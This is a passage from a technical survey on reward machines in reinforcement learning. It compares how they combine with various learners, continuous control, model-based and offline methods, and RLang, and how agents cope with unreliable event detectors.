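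In the earlier example of following a wall, three moves gave R = −2.71 and B = 0.729. If the critic estimates a value of 10 for the next choice point and 4 for the previous one, the advantage of following the wall is −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 − 4 = 0.58, so PPO makes that choice more likely. The program still allows the same policies, so the best of them is still the hierarchically optimal one. PPO may stop at a worse policy, whereas HAMQ-learning with a table provably converges to the best one.

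HAMQ-INT's shortcut for choices that follow each other directly also works with a critic. The value of choosing "get" is then the critic's value for the next choice point, which is an average over the directions the current policy might choose, whereas Q-learning would use the value of the best direction.

ALisp divides each Q-value into three parts, which are in one respect easier to learn on-policy. An off-policy learner has to make sure that all the parts refer to the same future choices. In the taxi example, one passenger earned the taxi 8 and left it able to earn another 10, while the other earned it 6 and left it able to earn 14. A learner that took the maximum of each part separately would get 8 + 14 = 22, more than the taxi can earn by choosing either passenger. It has to take both parts from the choice with the highest total, which is 20. An on-policy critic estimates every part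 for the current policy, so the parts always add up correctly. The same is true of the separate rewards for each thread in Concurrent ALisp.

The three-part division can also reduce noise. Suppose the taxi is four cells from its target and will drive directly there after its next move. Moving towards the target gives a total reward of −4, and moving away gives −6. If both moves are equally likely, their advantages are +1 and −1. Ordinary PPO may have to estimate these small differences from returns that include all the later fares, which could easily vary by 20 between episodes. With the division, the agent can stop adding up rewards when "navigate" ends, because later rewards don't depend on which direction it moved. It can't do this when choosing a passenger, since that choice affects where the taxi ends up.

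The main drawback of moving to PPO is that it can't keep using old experience. A program with long fixed stretches makes this worse, because it produces few decisions to learn from. If the agent reaches a choice point every 20 moves, 1,000 moves yield only 50 examples. PPO uses them for one round of training, while an off-policy learner could keep them in a buffer.

The policy sketches of Andreas and colleagues are the closest well-tested example of a partial program trained with policy gradients. They outperformed a neural-network HAM that learned off-policy, but they also used a separate critic for each task and trained on gradually harder tasks. The result therefore doesn't show which learning algorithm suits partial programs better.

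### Testing both families on the same machine

No published experiment seems to train on-policy and off-policy agents on the same reward machine with everything else equal. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues say that comparing general training methods with those designed for reward machines is outside the scope of their paper. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used a different algorithm in each environment. Varricchione and colleagues used Q-learning on grids and PPO in a continuous world. Voloshin and colleagues came closest, using both kinds of algorithm with the same two formulas on the same plane. But their Q-learning agents chose among five moves, while their PPO agents could move by any amount within a range.

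The water world would suit a fair comparison of DQN and PPO, because both can handle its continuous states and small set of actions. Both should get the same reward machine, event detector and shaping, and each should train with and without relabelled steps. Two more PPO agents would help explain the results, one that uses importance weights and one that starts some episodes in other machine states. Researchers should report real steps and computing time, since PPO may need more steps but process them faster.

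Experiments should also vary how much the stages of the task differ. If the second ball is usually in the same direction as the first, the agent needs similar actions in both stages, and uncorrected relabelling should do PPO little harm. It should do much more harm if the balls are on opposite sides. Repeating the experiments with a detector that is still learning would show how much outdated machine states hurt DQN, and whether recomputing the labels is enough to fix the problem.

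## Moving to continuous control, learned models and algorithm-neutral languages

An agent on a grid picks one of four moves, but an agent controlling a robot has to choose how much force to apply at each joint. DQN can't do this directly, because its network has one output for every action. Even with only five levels of force per joint, six joints give 5⁶ = 15,625 actions, and real forces vary continuously. DDPG avoids the problem with a second network, the actor, which outputs the forces. DDPG is off-policy, so it should be able to use a reward machine in the same ways as Q-learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints.

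### When machine states can share experience

In the first task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between points A and B as often as it could. Each lap earned a reward of 1,000, and every step carried a small penalty for using large forces. CRM completed nine laps to HRM's six, while plain DDPG never did better than random behaviour. In the second task, a chain of six machine states took the robot through points B, C, D and E to F, with a reward of 1,000 only at F. HRM did best on this task, and CRM was unreliable.

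Suppose the first task's machine has one state for running to B and another for running back to A, and gives a reward of 1,000 when the robot returns to A. An untrained robot that reaches A by chance without having visited B gets no reward. CRM also stores a copy of that step as if the robot had been on its way back, with the reward included. The robot therefore has a rewarded step to learn from the first time it reaches A, whereas with plain DDPG it must first reach B and then A.

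In the second task the points lie in a row, so the robot can't reach F without passing the others. By the time it gets there, the reward machine is already in the state where F is the next goal, and the real step gets the reward of 1,000. The copies of that step for earlier machine states get no reward, so CRM can't make the first reward come any sooner. After that first success, CRM can still use steps from the start of the run to learn about the last stage, which may be why it did slightly better than plain DDPG. HRM gets a bonus at every point, so it has rewards to learn from before the robot reaches F.

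Olivieri and colleagues later found a similar pattern with DDPG in a simulated car park, where CRM helped little when the goal was hard to find. A designer can check for this problem before training by asking whether the agent is likely to trigger the rewarded event at the wrong stage. In the coffee errand, the robot is likely to do so because it can easily walk into the office without coffee.

### One actor for each machine state

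Toro Icarte and colleagues left QRM out of the HalfCheetah results because they were unsure how to combine it with DDPG. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state, and its updates take the maximum over all actions, which is impossible when there are infinitely many actions. DDPG uses an actor to choose the action, but a single actor can't do this for several separate Q-functions.

One solution is to give each machine state its own actor. Yuan, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already built such a system for automata made from LTL formulas. Each automaton state q has an actor μ_q, a critic Q_q and a replay buffer. When a step takes the automaton from q to q′, the critic for q moves towards

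r + γ Q_q′(s′, μ_q′(s′))

The actor and critic for the next stage supply the value of what follows, so the stages fit together.

Yuan and colleagues trained simulated Mars rovers on satellite images. In a canyon area of about 457 by 323 km, the rover had to visit a site on the right and then one on the left without entering dangerous ground. It chose a direction at each step and moved a random distance of up to 2 km. With four sets of networks, the rover succeeded in 98.8% of tests, compared with 21.4% for standard DDPG. In a second task, the rover followed the route of the real rover Opportunity around a crater. With 13 sets of networks, it succeeded in all 200 tests, while standard DDPG never learned a stable policy.

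This system lacks the main advantage of QRM. After each step, it trains only the networks for the current automaton state, so a rover looking for the first site learns nothing about reaching the second. A small change could fix this. The program could copy each step into the buffer for every automaton state, with the reward and next state that the automaton would have given from that state.

Yuan and colleagues had first tried a single DDPG network that received the automaton state as an input, either as an integer or as a one-hot code (a list of zeros with a single 1). It performed poorly, and they blamed the codes for making some states look closer together than others. Integers do this, since 3 is closer to 4 than to 9, but all one-hot codes are equally far apart, so their explanation can't be complete. CRM's results on HalfCheetah also show that one network can handle several stages of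 a task.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Guided Modular Actor-Critic Learning for Continuous Systems under Temporal Objectives*, also used separate networks for each automaton state, and they updated the last stages first. An early stage can only learn from the value of the next one, so it makes sense to estimate the later value first. On a simulated car with a limited turning circle, the two changes together raised the success rate from 26.0% to 71.5%. This figure does not separate their effects.

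*Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2021) extended the design to motion planning, and *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) added reward shaping. The second system also tracks which accepting conditions the robot has met, which multiplies the number of automaton states. It assigns networks only to the states of the original, smaller automaton, so it needs fewer networks.

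### Shaping beyond gridworlds

Toro Icarte and colleagues concluded that shaping helps in discrete domains but not in continuous ones. Their evidence about continuous domains comes entirely from the water world, where the agent's observations are continuous but it has only a few actions. They did not test shaping on HalfCheetah because their method for calculating potentials works only for simple reward machines, and the HalfCheetah machines are not simple, since the penalty for large forces depends on the robot's actions.

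A designer could leave the penalty out of the calculation, because potential-based shaping keeps the same optimal policies for any fixed potential, even one calculated from a simplified machine. In the chain task with γ = 0.99, the values of the five stages would be 960.6, 970.3, 980.1, 990 and 1,000. With the negative potentials that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, a step on which the machine doesn't change state would earn an extra 9.6 in the first stage and 10 in the last. Such a small difference would probably give the robot little incentive to advance.

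Training software can also undermine the guarantee. Bahrpeyma examines when it still holds with replay buffers, critics that learn from their own estimates, and reward normalisation. Many programs normalise rewards by dividing each one by a running measure of how much rewards vary. Dividing by a fixed number would not affect the guarantee, but if the measure changes between two steps, the potential added at the first no longer cancels the potential subtracted at the second.

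The newer evidence for shaping again comes from a grid world. In *RM-VLM*, PPO agents learned faster with potentials calculated from the reward machine than with the machine's rewards alone. Adding a vision-language model's estimate of progress towards the next event sometimes sped up early learning but could lower the final success rate. On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, agents trained offline scored lower with this estimate than without it on three tasks and slightly higher on one. The robot-arm tests all included the machine's potentials, so they don't show how much those potentials contribute on their own.

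### Six gaits on a real robot

The best test of reward machines on hardware so far used a four-legged robot. DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, described six gaits with machines of two to five states. The events depend only on which feet are touching the ground. For a trot, the machine enters one state when only the front-left and back-right feet are on the ground, and the other state when only the opposite pair is. Every time step earns a reward for moving at the commanded speed without wasting energy, and a change of machine state multiplies that time step's reward by 1,000.

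With these rewards alone, the robot would step as fast as possible to collect the bonus more often. DeFazio and colleagues therefore added a command that sets the minimum number of time steps between state changes (6 to 12 for most gaits). The policy also receives the time since the last change, because the reward now depends on it.

They trained the policies with PPO on 4,096 simulated robots at once. Most gaits took 100 million steps, or about 23 days of walking at 50 decisions per second, but only about eight minutes for each robot. Running so many simulations in parallel makes PPO suitable for such work even though it can't use CRM.

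For comparison, other agents received the same rewards but could not observe the machine state. They learned more slowly on all six gaits, even when they could see their foot contacts and the previous 12 time steps. This is a cleaner test than most, because only the agents' inputs differed. However, 12 steps contain just one or two changes of machine state, too few to show the whole sequence for the more complex gaits, so a recurrent network might have done better.

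All six policies then worked on a real Unitree A1 robot without further training. On an outdoor concrete path, the robot followed the intended foot patterns and changed its stepping rate on command. Force sensors in its feet detect contact directly, which makes recognising events much easier than it is for a robot that relies on a camera. The robot-arm results in *RM-VLM* and in the work of Creus Castanyer and colleagues come from simulators.

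### Planning with a learned model

A model-based agent estimates the environment's transition probabilities from experience and then plans with them. If it is given the reward machine, it has to estimate only p(s′ | s, a), because the machine's rules and the labelling function supply the rest of the cross-product. On the 108-cell grid with four moves, the patrol's four machine states give 4 × 432 = 1,728 state-action pairs, so collecting 100 samples of each takes at least 172,800 steps. An agent that uses one environment model for all four machine states needs samples of only 432 pairs, which lowers the minimum to 43,200 steps. It can then plan for a different reward machine over the same events without taking any more steps in the environment.

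Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, analysed this kind of saving mathematically. Regret is how much less reward an agent earns while learning than the best policy would have earned. Their machines are probabilistic, so the same event can have different results, and the agent doesn't know the dynamics at first. They gave a model-based algorithm that uses the machine's structure, and proved an upper bound on its regret that improves on the bounds for existing algorithms that ignore the structure. They also proved a lower bound on the regret that any algorithm must incur in this setting.

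Planners can also use the machine to guide a search. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) cites a method by Velasquez and colleagues that uses an automaton to shape rewards for Monte Carlo tree search. This search simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

It is less clear how well this works with the neural networks that model-based agents use for images. Many of these networks predict a compressed description of the next image, not the image itself. A detector that recognises coffee in a picture doesn't work on such a description, so the agent would also have to learn to recognise events in its predictions.

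### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline agent learns from recorded episodes and can't try anything new, but a reward machine can supply rewards that weren't recorded. A program detects the events in each episode, runs the machine over them, and labels every step with the machine state and reward. A second machine can give the same episodes different rewards, so one dataset can serve several tasks.

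*RM-VLM* did this with four tasks in each of three environments, using episodes without rewards or event labels. Most of its tests used implicit Q-learning. It repeated the robot-arm tests with flow Q-learning, a method for continuous actions, and again found gains over agents without a machine. On the grid, it also trained PPO agents through direct interaction. Calling the full vision-language model at every step would have been impractical, so a small network imitated its labels. These agents performed as well as agents whose detector had learned from correct labels. The same type of reward machine therefore worked with three quite different learning methods. The offline tests still used a fixed number of trials in the environment to choose the best version of each policy.

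CRM could copy the recorded steps and relabel them with other machine states. In a log of robots that only ever patrolled, steps into the office would then become examples of successful coffee deliveries. But copying can't add moves that the log doesn't contain. Some copies would also be useless because they describe impossible situations, such as an image of an open drawer paired with the stage "drawer not yet opened". *RM-VLM* does not include this relabelling. It describes an earlier offline method, by Sun and Wu, as filtering the recorded steps to get a cleaner dataset.

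### RLang, a language for any part of the problem

A reward machine describes only the task, but a person may also know that walls stop the agent or that firing an engine slows a falling spacecraft. *RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2023) is a language for expressing both kinds of knowledge without reference to a particular learning algorithm. A person can use it to name parts of the state, define goals and options, forbid actions, suggest a policy, and predict the next state or reward.

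The RLang software turns a program into two objects that a learner can query. One is a partial model of the environment's transitions and rewards, and the other contains any options and the suggested policy. A query returns "unknown" if the program doesn't provide the information.

One test uses a 6-by-6 grid with four lava pits, a wall and a goal. In shortened form, the program is:

```
Effect move:
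    if A == left:   y' -> y - 1
    if A == right:  y' -> y + 1
    (up and down change x in the same way)

Effect dynamics:
    if at_wall:  S' -> S
    otherwise:   -> move

Effect rewards:
    if in_lava:  Reward -1
    if at_goal:  Reward 1

Effect main:
    -> dynamics
    -> rewards
```

S is the current state, A is the action, and a prime marks a value after the action. Suppose the agent is at (3, 3) and considers moving left. It isn't at a wall, so "dynamics" uses "move", which predicts (3, 2). That cell is a lava pit, so "rewards" gives it −1. From (5, 2), the program predicts that moving left leads to the goal at (5, 1), with a reward of 1.

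The program is wrong about one important fact. It predicts that every move succeeds, but a third of them fail and send the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Whether this matters depends on how the learner uses the program, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues had to decide this separately for each one:

| Learner | Test | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Lava grid | Value iteration on the partial model to set the first Q-values, with 0 where the model has no answer |
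| R-Max, a model-based method | Lava grid | The same first Q-values, plus first entries in the agent's own model |
| DOORmax, a model-based method for objects | Taxi | First estimates of transitions and rewards |
| PPO | Landing a spacecraft | A random choice between the program's policy and the network's, with the mix changing during training |
| Double DQN | Crafting game | A learner for each unfinished option, with a reward of 1 for completing it, and another to choose between options |

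Q-learning can recover from the mistake because the program sets only its starting values, which real steps correct. In R-Max, an agent relies on its estimate for an action after 30 samples. The researchers counted the program's prediction as one sample, so the agent still needed 29 of its own.

PPO needs more care because it assumes that its data come from the policy it is training. Suppose the program controls the agent half the time and would certainly fire the main engine, while the network would fire it with probability 0.2. The agent then fires the engine with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the programmer has to calculate PPO's ratios from 0.6 instead of 0.2.

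Agents with a program learned faster than agents without one in all the main demonstrations, over five seeds each. The lava comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit for Q-learning, because the agent with the program took random exploratory actions 1% of the time and the agent without it 10%. In another task, getting a car with a weak engine up a hill, the program nearly succeeded without any learning. It was a five-line policy that accelerated in whichever direction the car was already moving, and it averaged −119, where −110 counts as solving the task.

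RLang lets people write down what they know in a form that doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, but each learner still needs its own code to use that information. The researchers suggest choosing the learner that can use the most kinds of information in a given program.

RLang's statements are all about the current state, action and next state, so it can't express the coffee errand's reward unless the state records whether the robot has coffee. A reward machine could supply that memory if its state were added to S. The RLang program could then describe how the robot moves, while the machine kept track of the task.

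### What works with which learner

The plain cross-product takes the opposite approach to RLang by giving the learner only one more input and a reward, which almost any learner can use. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used it with DQN, PPO, SAC and Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, by adding only the machine's state and rewards. Parac and colleagues point out that it works with Q-learning and DDPG for the same reason. However, the learner then has to learn what the stages have in common, whereas CRM and a shared environment model provide that knowledge.

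In the table below, "unchanged" means the learning algorithm stays the same, although it may receive extra inputs, rewards or data. The combination may still learn poorly. Shaping, for example, needs no change to DQN but made it perform worse in the water world. Combinations marked "untested" may well work, but there seem to be no published experiments with them.

| Interface | Q-learning, DQN | DDPG, SAC | PPO, A2C | Model-based | Offline |
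|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine state as an input | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| CRM | Unchanged | Unchanged | Needs adaptation | Needs adaptation | Untested |
| HRM | Unchanged | Needs adaptation: DQN chooses the options | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Separate networks for each machine state | Needs adaptation | Needs adaptation | Needs adaptation | Untested | Untested |
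| Shaping from the machine | Unchanged | Unchanged for simple machines | Unchanged | Needs adaptation | Unchanged |
| Partial program (HAM) | Needs adaptation | Untested | Untested | Unchanged on the reduced problem | Untested |
| RLang program | Needs adaptation | Untested | Needs adaptation | Needs adaptation | Untested |

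## When the event detectors make mistakes

A reward machine works with almost any learning algorithm, but only if something reports which events have happened. In most experiments so far, a few lines of code detected events by reading the simulator's variables, and never made a mistake. A robot in a real building has to recognise events with cameras and other sensors, so it can make mistakes. Partial programs and logical formulas have the same weakness, because they also depend on tests such as "has the robot arrived?".

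### What one false report does

Suppose the coffee errand lasts 50 steps and the detector has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each. If the mistakes are independent, an episode has none with probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, so about 64% of episodes contain at least one. The effect of a mistake depends on the machine's state:

| Mistake | In u₀ (no coffee) | In u₁ (has coffee) |
|---|---|---|
| False report of coffee | moves to u₁ | no effect |
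| Missed coffee | stays in u₀ | no effect |
| False report of the office | no effect | ends the episode as a success |
| False report of a decoration | ends the episode as a failure | ends the episode as a failure |

After a false report of coffee, the machine stays in the wrong state for the rest of the episode because it has no transition from u₁ back to u₀. The robot then goes to the office with nothing to deliver. If the machine also supplies the reward, the robot gets a reward of 1 for this and learns to do it again.

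Rare events make the problem worse. If the robot spends 10,800 steps evenly across the 108 cells, two of which have coffee, it is at a coffee machine for 200 steps and elsewhere for 10,600. A detector with a 2% error rate gives 196 correct reports of coffee and 212 false ones, so only 48% of its coffee reports are correct. Parac and colleagues do the same calculation for an error rate of 1% and get 65%.

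### Keeping a probability for each machine state

In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared several ways for an agent to deal with unreliable detectors. The simplest, which they call Naive, is to treat every report as true. Another is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each machine state. After each step, the agent updates its belief b:

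b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(L)

The sum runs over all machine states u and sets of events L for which δᵤ(u, L) = u′, and P(L) is the probability that exactly those events happened. If the robot starts in u₀ and a report of coffee has a 65% chance of being right, the new belief is 0.35 for u₀ and 0.65 for u₁. The policy takes these numbers as input, so it can learn to check a second coffee machine when the belief in u₁ is low and the detour is short.

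The reward has to change too. Parac and colleagues use machines that give 1 for success and −1 for failure. Under uncertainty, their agent's reward is the increase in its estimated probability of success minus the increase in its estimated probability of failure. If the probability of a completed delivery rises from 0 to 0.6 and the probability of failure stays the same, the reward is 0.6.

### When repeated reports are not new evidence

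This update treats every report as a separate chance that the event happened. Suppose the robot stays in the same cell and gets the same 65% report three times. Its belief in u₁ rises to 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, then 1 − 0.35² = 0.88, then 1 − 0.35³ = 0.96. But if a coffee-coloured poster triggered the first report, it will trigger the next two as well, and the belief should stay at 0.65.

Li and colleagues built test environments around this problem. In one, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it gives a cell a 0.3 chance of containing gold and digs there k times. An update that treats the digs as independent puts the probability that the robot has gold at 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.83 after five digs. The true probability is still 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

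In another example, a robot has to make sure that three kitchen chores are done, and each has a 1/3 chance of being done already. The robot can't see the kitchen from the hall. After ten steps in the hall, the update gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ = 0.98 of being done, and gives a probability of 0.95 that all three are done. The correct probability for all three is 1/27, or about 0.04.

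The update also can't correct an earlier mistake. A robot that is 50% sure it has coffee and then clearly sees its empty tray should conclude that it has none. But since no event leads from u₁ to u₀, the belief in u₁ can never fall below 0.5.

### Predicting the machine state from the whole history

The third method Li and colleagues tested, temporal dependency modelling, replaces the step-by-step update with a recurrent network that takes in everything the agent has observed and done and outputs a probability for each machine state. The network can learn that looking at the same cell ten times gives no more evidence than looking once. The researchers proved that, even with ideal models, of the three methods only this one can always give the correct probabilities when the agent sees only part of the environment.

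The gold mine needed no trained networks. The researchers set the detector's probabilities by hand, and their version of the third method simply ignored repeated digs in the same cell. The agents there used Q-learning. For each of the other environments, the researchers trained networks on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled with the true events and machine states, and then trained policies with PPO. They ran each method eight times, and the agents behaved quite differently:

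| Environment | Every report treated as true | Independent updates | Prediction from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs up pyrite and leaves | digs repeatedly in one place | digs in several places |
| Traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and does the chores | stays outside | goes in and does the chores |

In the traffic task, the agent can't see the light when reversing. The light is less than 50% likely to be red, so the Naive method rounds the chance of a violation down to "no violation". In the kitchen, the same rounding happens to help. The method rounds a 1/3 chance that a chore is done down to "not done", so the robot goes in to look.

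Prediction from history did about as well as a perfect detector in all four environments, including one where a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. Recurrent PPO without a reward machine made little progress. However, the method needs the true machine state during training, and a network trained for one reward machine doesn't work for another. In the traffic and kitchen tasks, the researchers also kept training the networks on newly labelled data while the policy learned. A designer without a perfect labelling function couldn't do this.

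### Using what is physically possible

*RM-VLM* keeps the step-by-step belief but adds two kinds of knowledge: how often the detector errs on each event, and which events can occur together in each machine state. In its grid of coloured shapes, every object has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without any shape is suspicious. Suppose the agent has to reach a red object, and the detector catches 90% of true events and gives false alarms 5% of the time. There are two main explanations for the report:

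- The cell is empty and "red" is a false alarm. This has a relative weight of 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.043.
- The agent is on one of the two red objects and the detector missed the shape. This has a weight of 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.003.

The agent therefore stays about 94% sure that it has not reached a red object. If the detector reports both "red" and "circle", the probability of success rises to 84%.

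This update can also reverse a mistake. If one machine state implies that a drawer is open but the detector keeps reporting it closed, the belief moves back to states in which the drawer is closed.

The reward also depends on the agent's belief about the machine's state. At each step, the agent estimates the total reward the machine has given so far, averaged over that belief, and receives the change in the estimate as its reward. If the estimate rises from 0 to 0.84 and later evidence lowers it to 0.10, the agent receives 0.84 and then −0.74. Apart from the effect of discounting, the agent gains nothing from a false alarm that it later recognises. When the machine's state is certain, this reward is the same as the ordinary one.

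To test the update, the researchers randomly flipped correct event labels in the grid task of visiting six objects in a set order of colours:

| Chance of flipping each label | Episodes with a wrong machine state under Naive | Success, Naive | Success, independent updates | Success, full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
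| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Keeping a belief was worse than ignoring the uncertainty here unless the agent also had the knowledge about colours and shapes. But on a task where the agent had to avoid triangles, independent updates beat Naive at the higher noise levels, with 0.59 against 0.42 at 5% noise. The full update needs reasonable estimates of the error rates, which the researchers got from a small set of labelled episodes. With 5% of labels flipped, assuming a 10% error rate reduced success to zero, while assuming 2.5% did no harm.

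These flips were independent, but a real detector tends to repeat its mistakes. The robot-arm tests are more realistic because the errors came from the vision-language model itself. It recognised a cube in a drawer with 99% accuracy, but was right only 59% of the time about whether a window was fully open, when always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time. On the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, the full update succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 16% for Naive and 97% with perfect labels. The full update's machines also had extra states, such as "unlocked", so the gain over Naive isn't due to the update alone. A different offline learning algorithm reached 92% with the same imperfect labels, so the detector can't be the only cause of the shortfall.

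### Learning the machine from unreliable reports

If the agent also has to learn the reward machine, it can learn a false report as part of the task. ISA looks for an automaton that fits every trace, so the automaton would have to account for each false alarm. Parac and colleagues changed this in Prob-IRM, which allows for errors in some traces.

Suppose an episode succeeded and there is a 65% chance that the robot visited the coffee machine before the office. Prob-IRM draws ten possible versions of the episode. On average, six or seven contain "coffee, office" and the rest contain only "office". A logic-programming system then searches for the reward machine that minimizes its size plus the penalties for versions it doesn't fit. Versions that come up often carry larger penalties, so adding a transition to fit an occasional false alarm would increase the total more than it reduces the penalties.

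The agent can't tell from a single noisy episode whether its machine is wrong. It therefore compares its final belief with how each episode ended, and learns a new machine when the average mismatch is too large. The threshold roughly corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability of 55%. Valid but rare routes could disappear from the data as the policy improves, so the agent also generates examples from its current machine.

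Parac and colleagues tested this with PPO in the office and water worlds, with sensor confidence at 100%, 90% and 80%. Prob-IRM nearly always matched agents given a hand-written machine, though it took longer to learn. ISA did much worse as soon as there was noise. Recurrent PPO solved only the two easier water-world tasks, and did so slowly.

The noise was milder than a confidence of 80% suggests. At that confidence, a report is right 80% of the time, and because coffee is in only two of 108 cells, the sensor can be wrong on only about 0.5% of steps. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first event in the task were noisy. When the agent had to visit longer sequences of places at 80% confidence, performance began to fall at four places and collapsed at five. With five uncertain events, a sampled version of a successful episode contains all of them with a probability of only 0.8⁵ =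 0.33.

In another test, all the sensors in the coffee errand were noisy, and the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, the probability assigned to the "finished" state rose a little at each step, and the episode ended once it passed 50%. The learned machine slowed this rise. Parac and colleagues say that correlated reports had little practical effect in their experiments, but this result shows that small errors can still add up and end an episode early.

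### Learning the detector from the reward

Like DeepDFA, neural reward machines train a neural network to detect events by making the machine's predicted reward match the real one, so they don't need a detector in advance.

Suppose the robot visits the coffee machine and then the office, and the network gives the two events probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. The predicted reward is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The real reward is 1, so training raises both probabilities. If the robot goes to the office without coffee and gets a reward of 0, training lowers the probability of "coffee" for the places it did visit. Over many episodes, the network learns which observations count as coffee without labelled examples.

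Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, also removed the need to know the machine in advance. They make the entries of the transition and reward tables trainable, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. A temperature setting pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the result behaves more like an ordinary machine. The designer chooses only how many events and states there are.

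Dewidar and Umili trained A2C agents to visit or avoid objects on a grid, which the agents observed as either coordinates or images, with five seeds per task. The agents generally got more reward than recurrent networks, especially when some objects were forbidden. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate penalty for touching a forbidden object, which makes the cause of the reward easy to identify. Giving the machine 30 states instead of 5 made little difference. But they gave it the correct number of events, which a designer often wouldn't know.

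The method also loses part of what makes reward machines useful, because a person can't easily write the next task with its learned events. These events have no names and are whatever helps to predict the reward. The method also uses the independent belief update, so repeated reports can distort its beliefs in the same way.

### Has the hard problem only moved?

Supporters of reward machines argue that event detectors are easier to build than complete reward functions. Many tasks can share a detector for "the robot is holding the red box", for example. Li and colleagues (2024) add that a noisy detector is easier to get than a perfect one, since it may be an existing sensor or a pretrained model. In their traffic task, GPT-4o worked nearly as well as a detector trained on labelled data, though it only had to name the colour of a cell in a drawing.

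Critics reply that recognising events is the hard part, and that a reward machine does not do it. Work on reward machines usually assumes that the machine and the event detector are supplied in advance, an assumption Dewidar and Umili call a "critical bottleneck".

The best evidence for the supporters comes from 2025, when Li, Klassen and colleagues, in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, trained both kinds of model on the same data. For a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, they recorded 350 episodes and labelled each step with the true events. One network learned to detect the events, and reward machines combined its outputs into rewards. Another learned to predict the rewards of the test tasks directly. Both also learned to estimate progress for reward shaping. These are the average returns over five runs:

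| Task | Event detectors and reward machine | Direct reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the red box and hold it | 1,538 | 0 |
| Pick up three boxes in order | 1.00 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 0 |

The direct model gave high rewards for the wrong behaviour, and the agents learned to exploit it. In the recorded episodes, the robot never handled more than one box, so the direct model had no successful example of the three-box task. Detectors have an advantage here because they can learn from single events, which appear in ordinary data even when complete successes don't. But the comparison doesn't show which model is easier to train when successful examples are available. The detectors also needed the estimates of progress, without which the agents scored 0 on every robot-arm task.

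The labels came from hand-written code with access to the simulator, so the experiment doesn't measure how much work it would take a person to produce them. *RM-VLM* partly addresses this, because its vision-language model labelled the events without any training on them, and was better at this than at judging whole tasks.

Other results support the critics. When Parac and colleagues replaced their simulated sensors with simple trained classifiers, even agents with a correct hand-written machine learned suboptimal policies. The decoration detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms, averaged only 0.59. The window example in *RM-VLM* shows that a current model can still fail on a question that sounds easy. Li and colleagues also acknowledge in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that a proposition can be ambiguous. A reward machine specifies exactly what to do after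 "coffee" but leaves open whether a half-empty cup counts.

Researchers could settle the question by giving two teams the same number of hours to label video from a real robot. One team would label events and the other would label the success or progress of whole tasks, and both sets of video should include successful attempts. Each team would then train agents on one, five and twenty tasks, and people would judge the agents' final behaviour. If three event detectors take nine hours to label and each whole-task reward takes five, the detectors need more labelling time for one task but less for two or more, provided the tasks use the same events. The test should keep the detectors' natural mistakes, because randomly flipped labels leave out the errors that repeat whenever the robot looks at the same thing.
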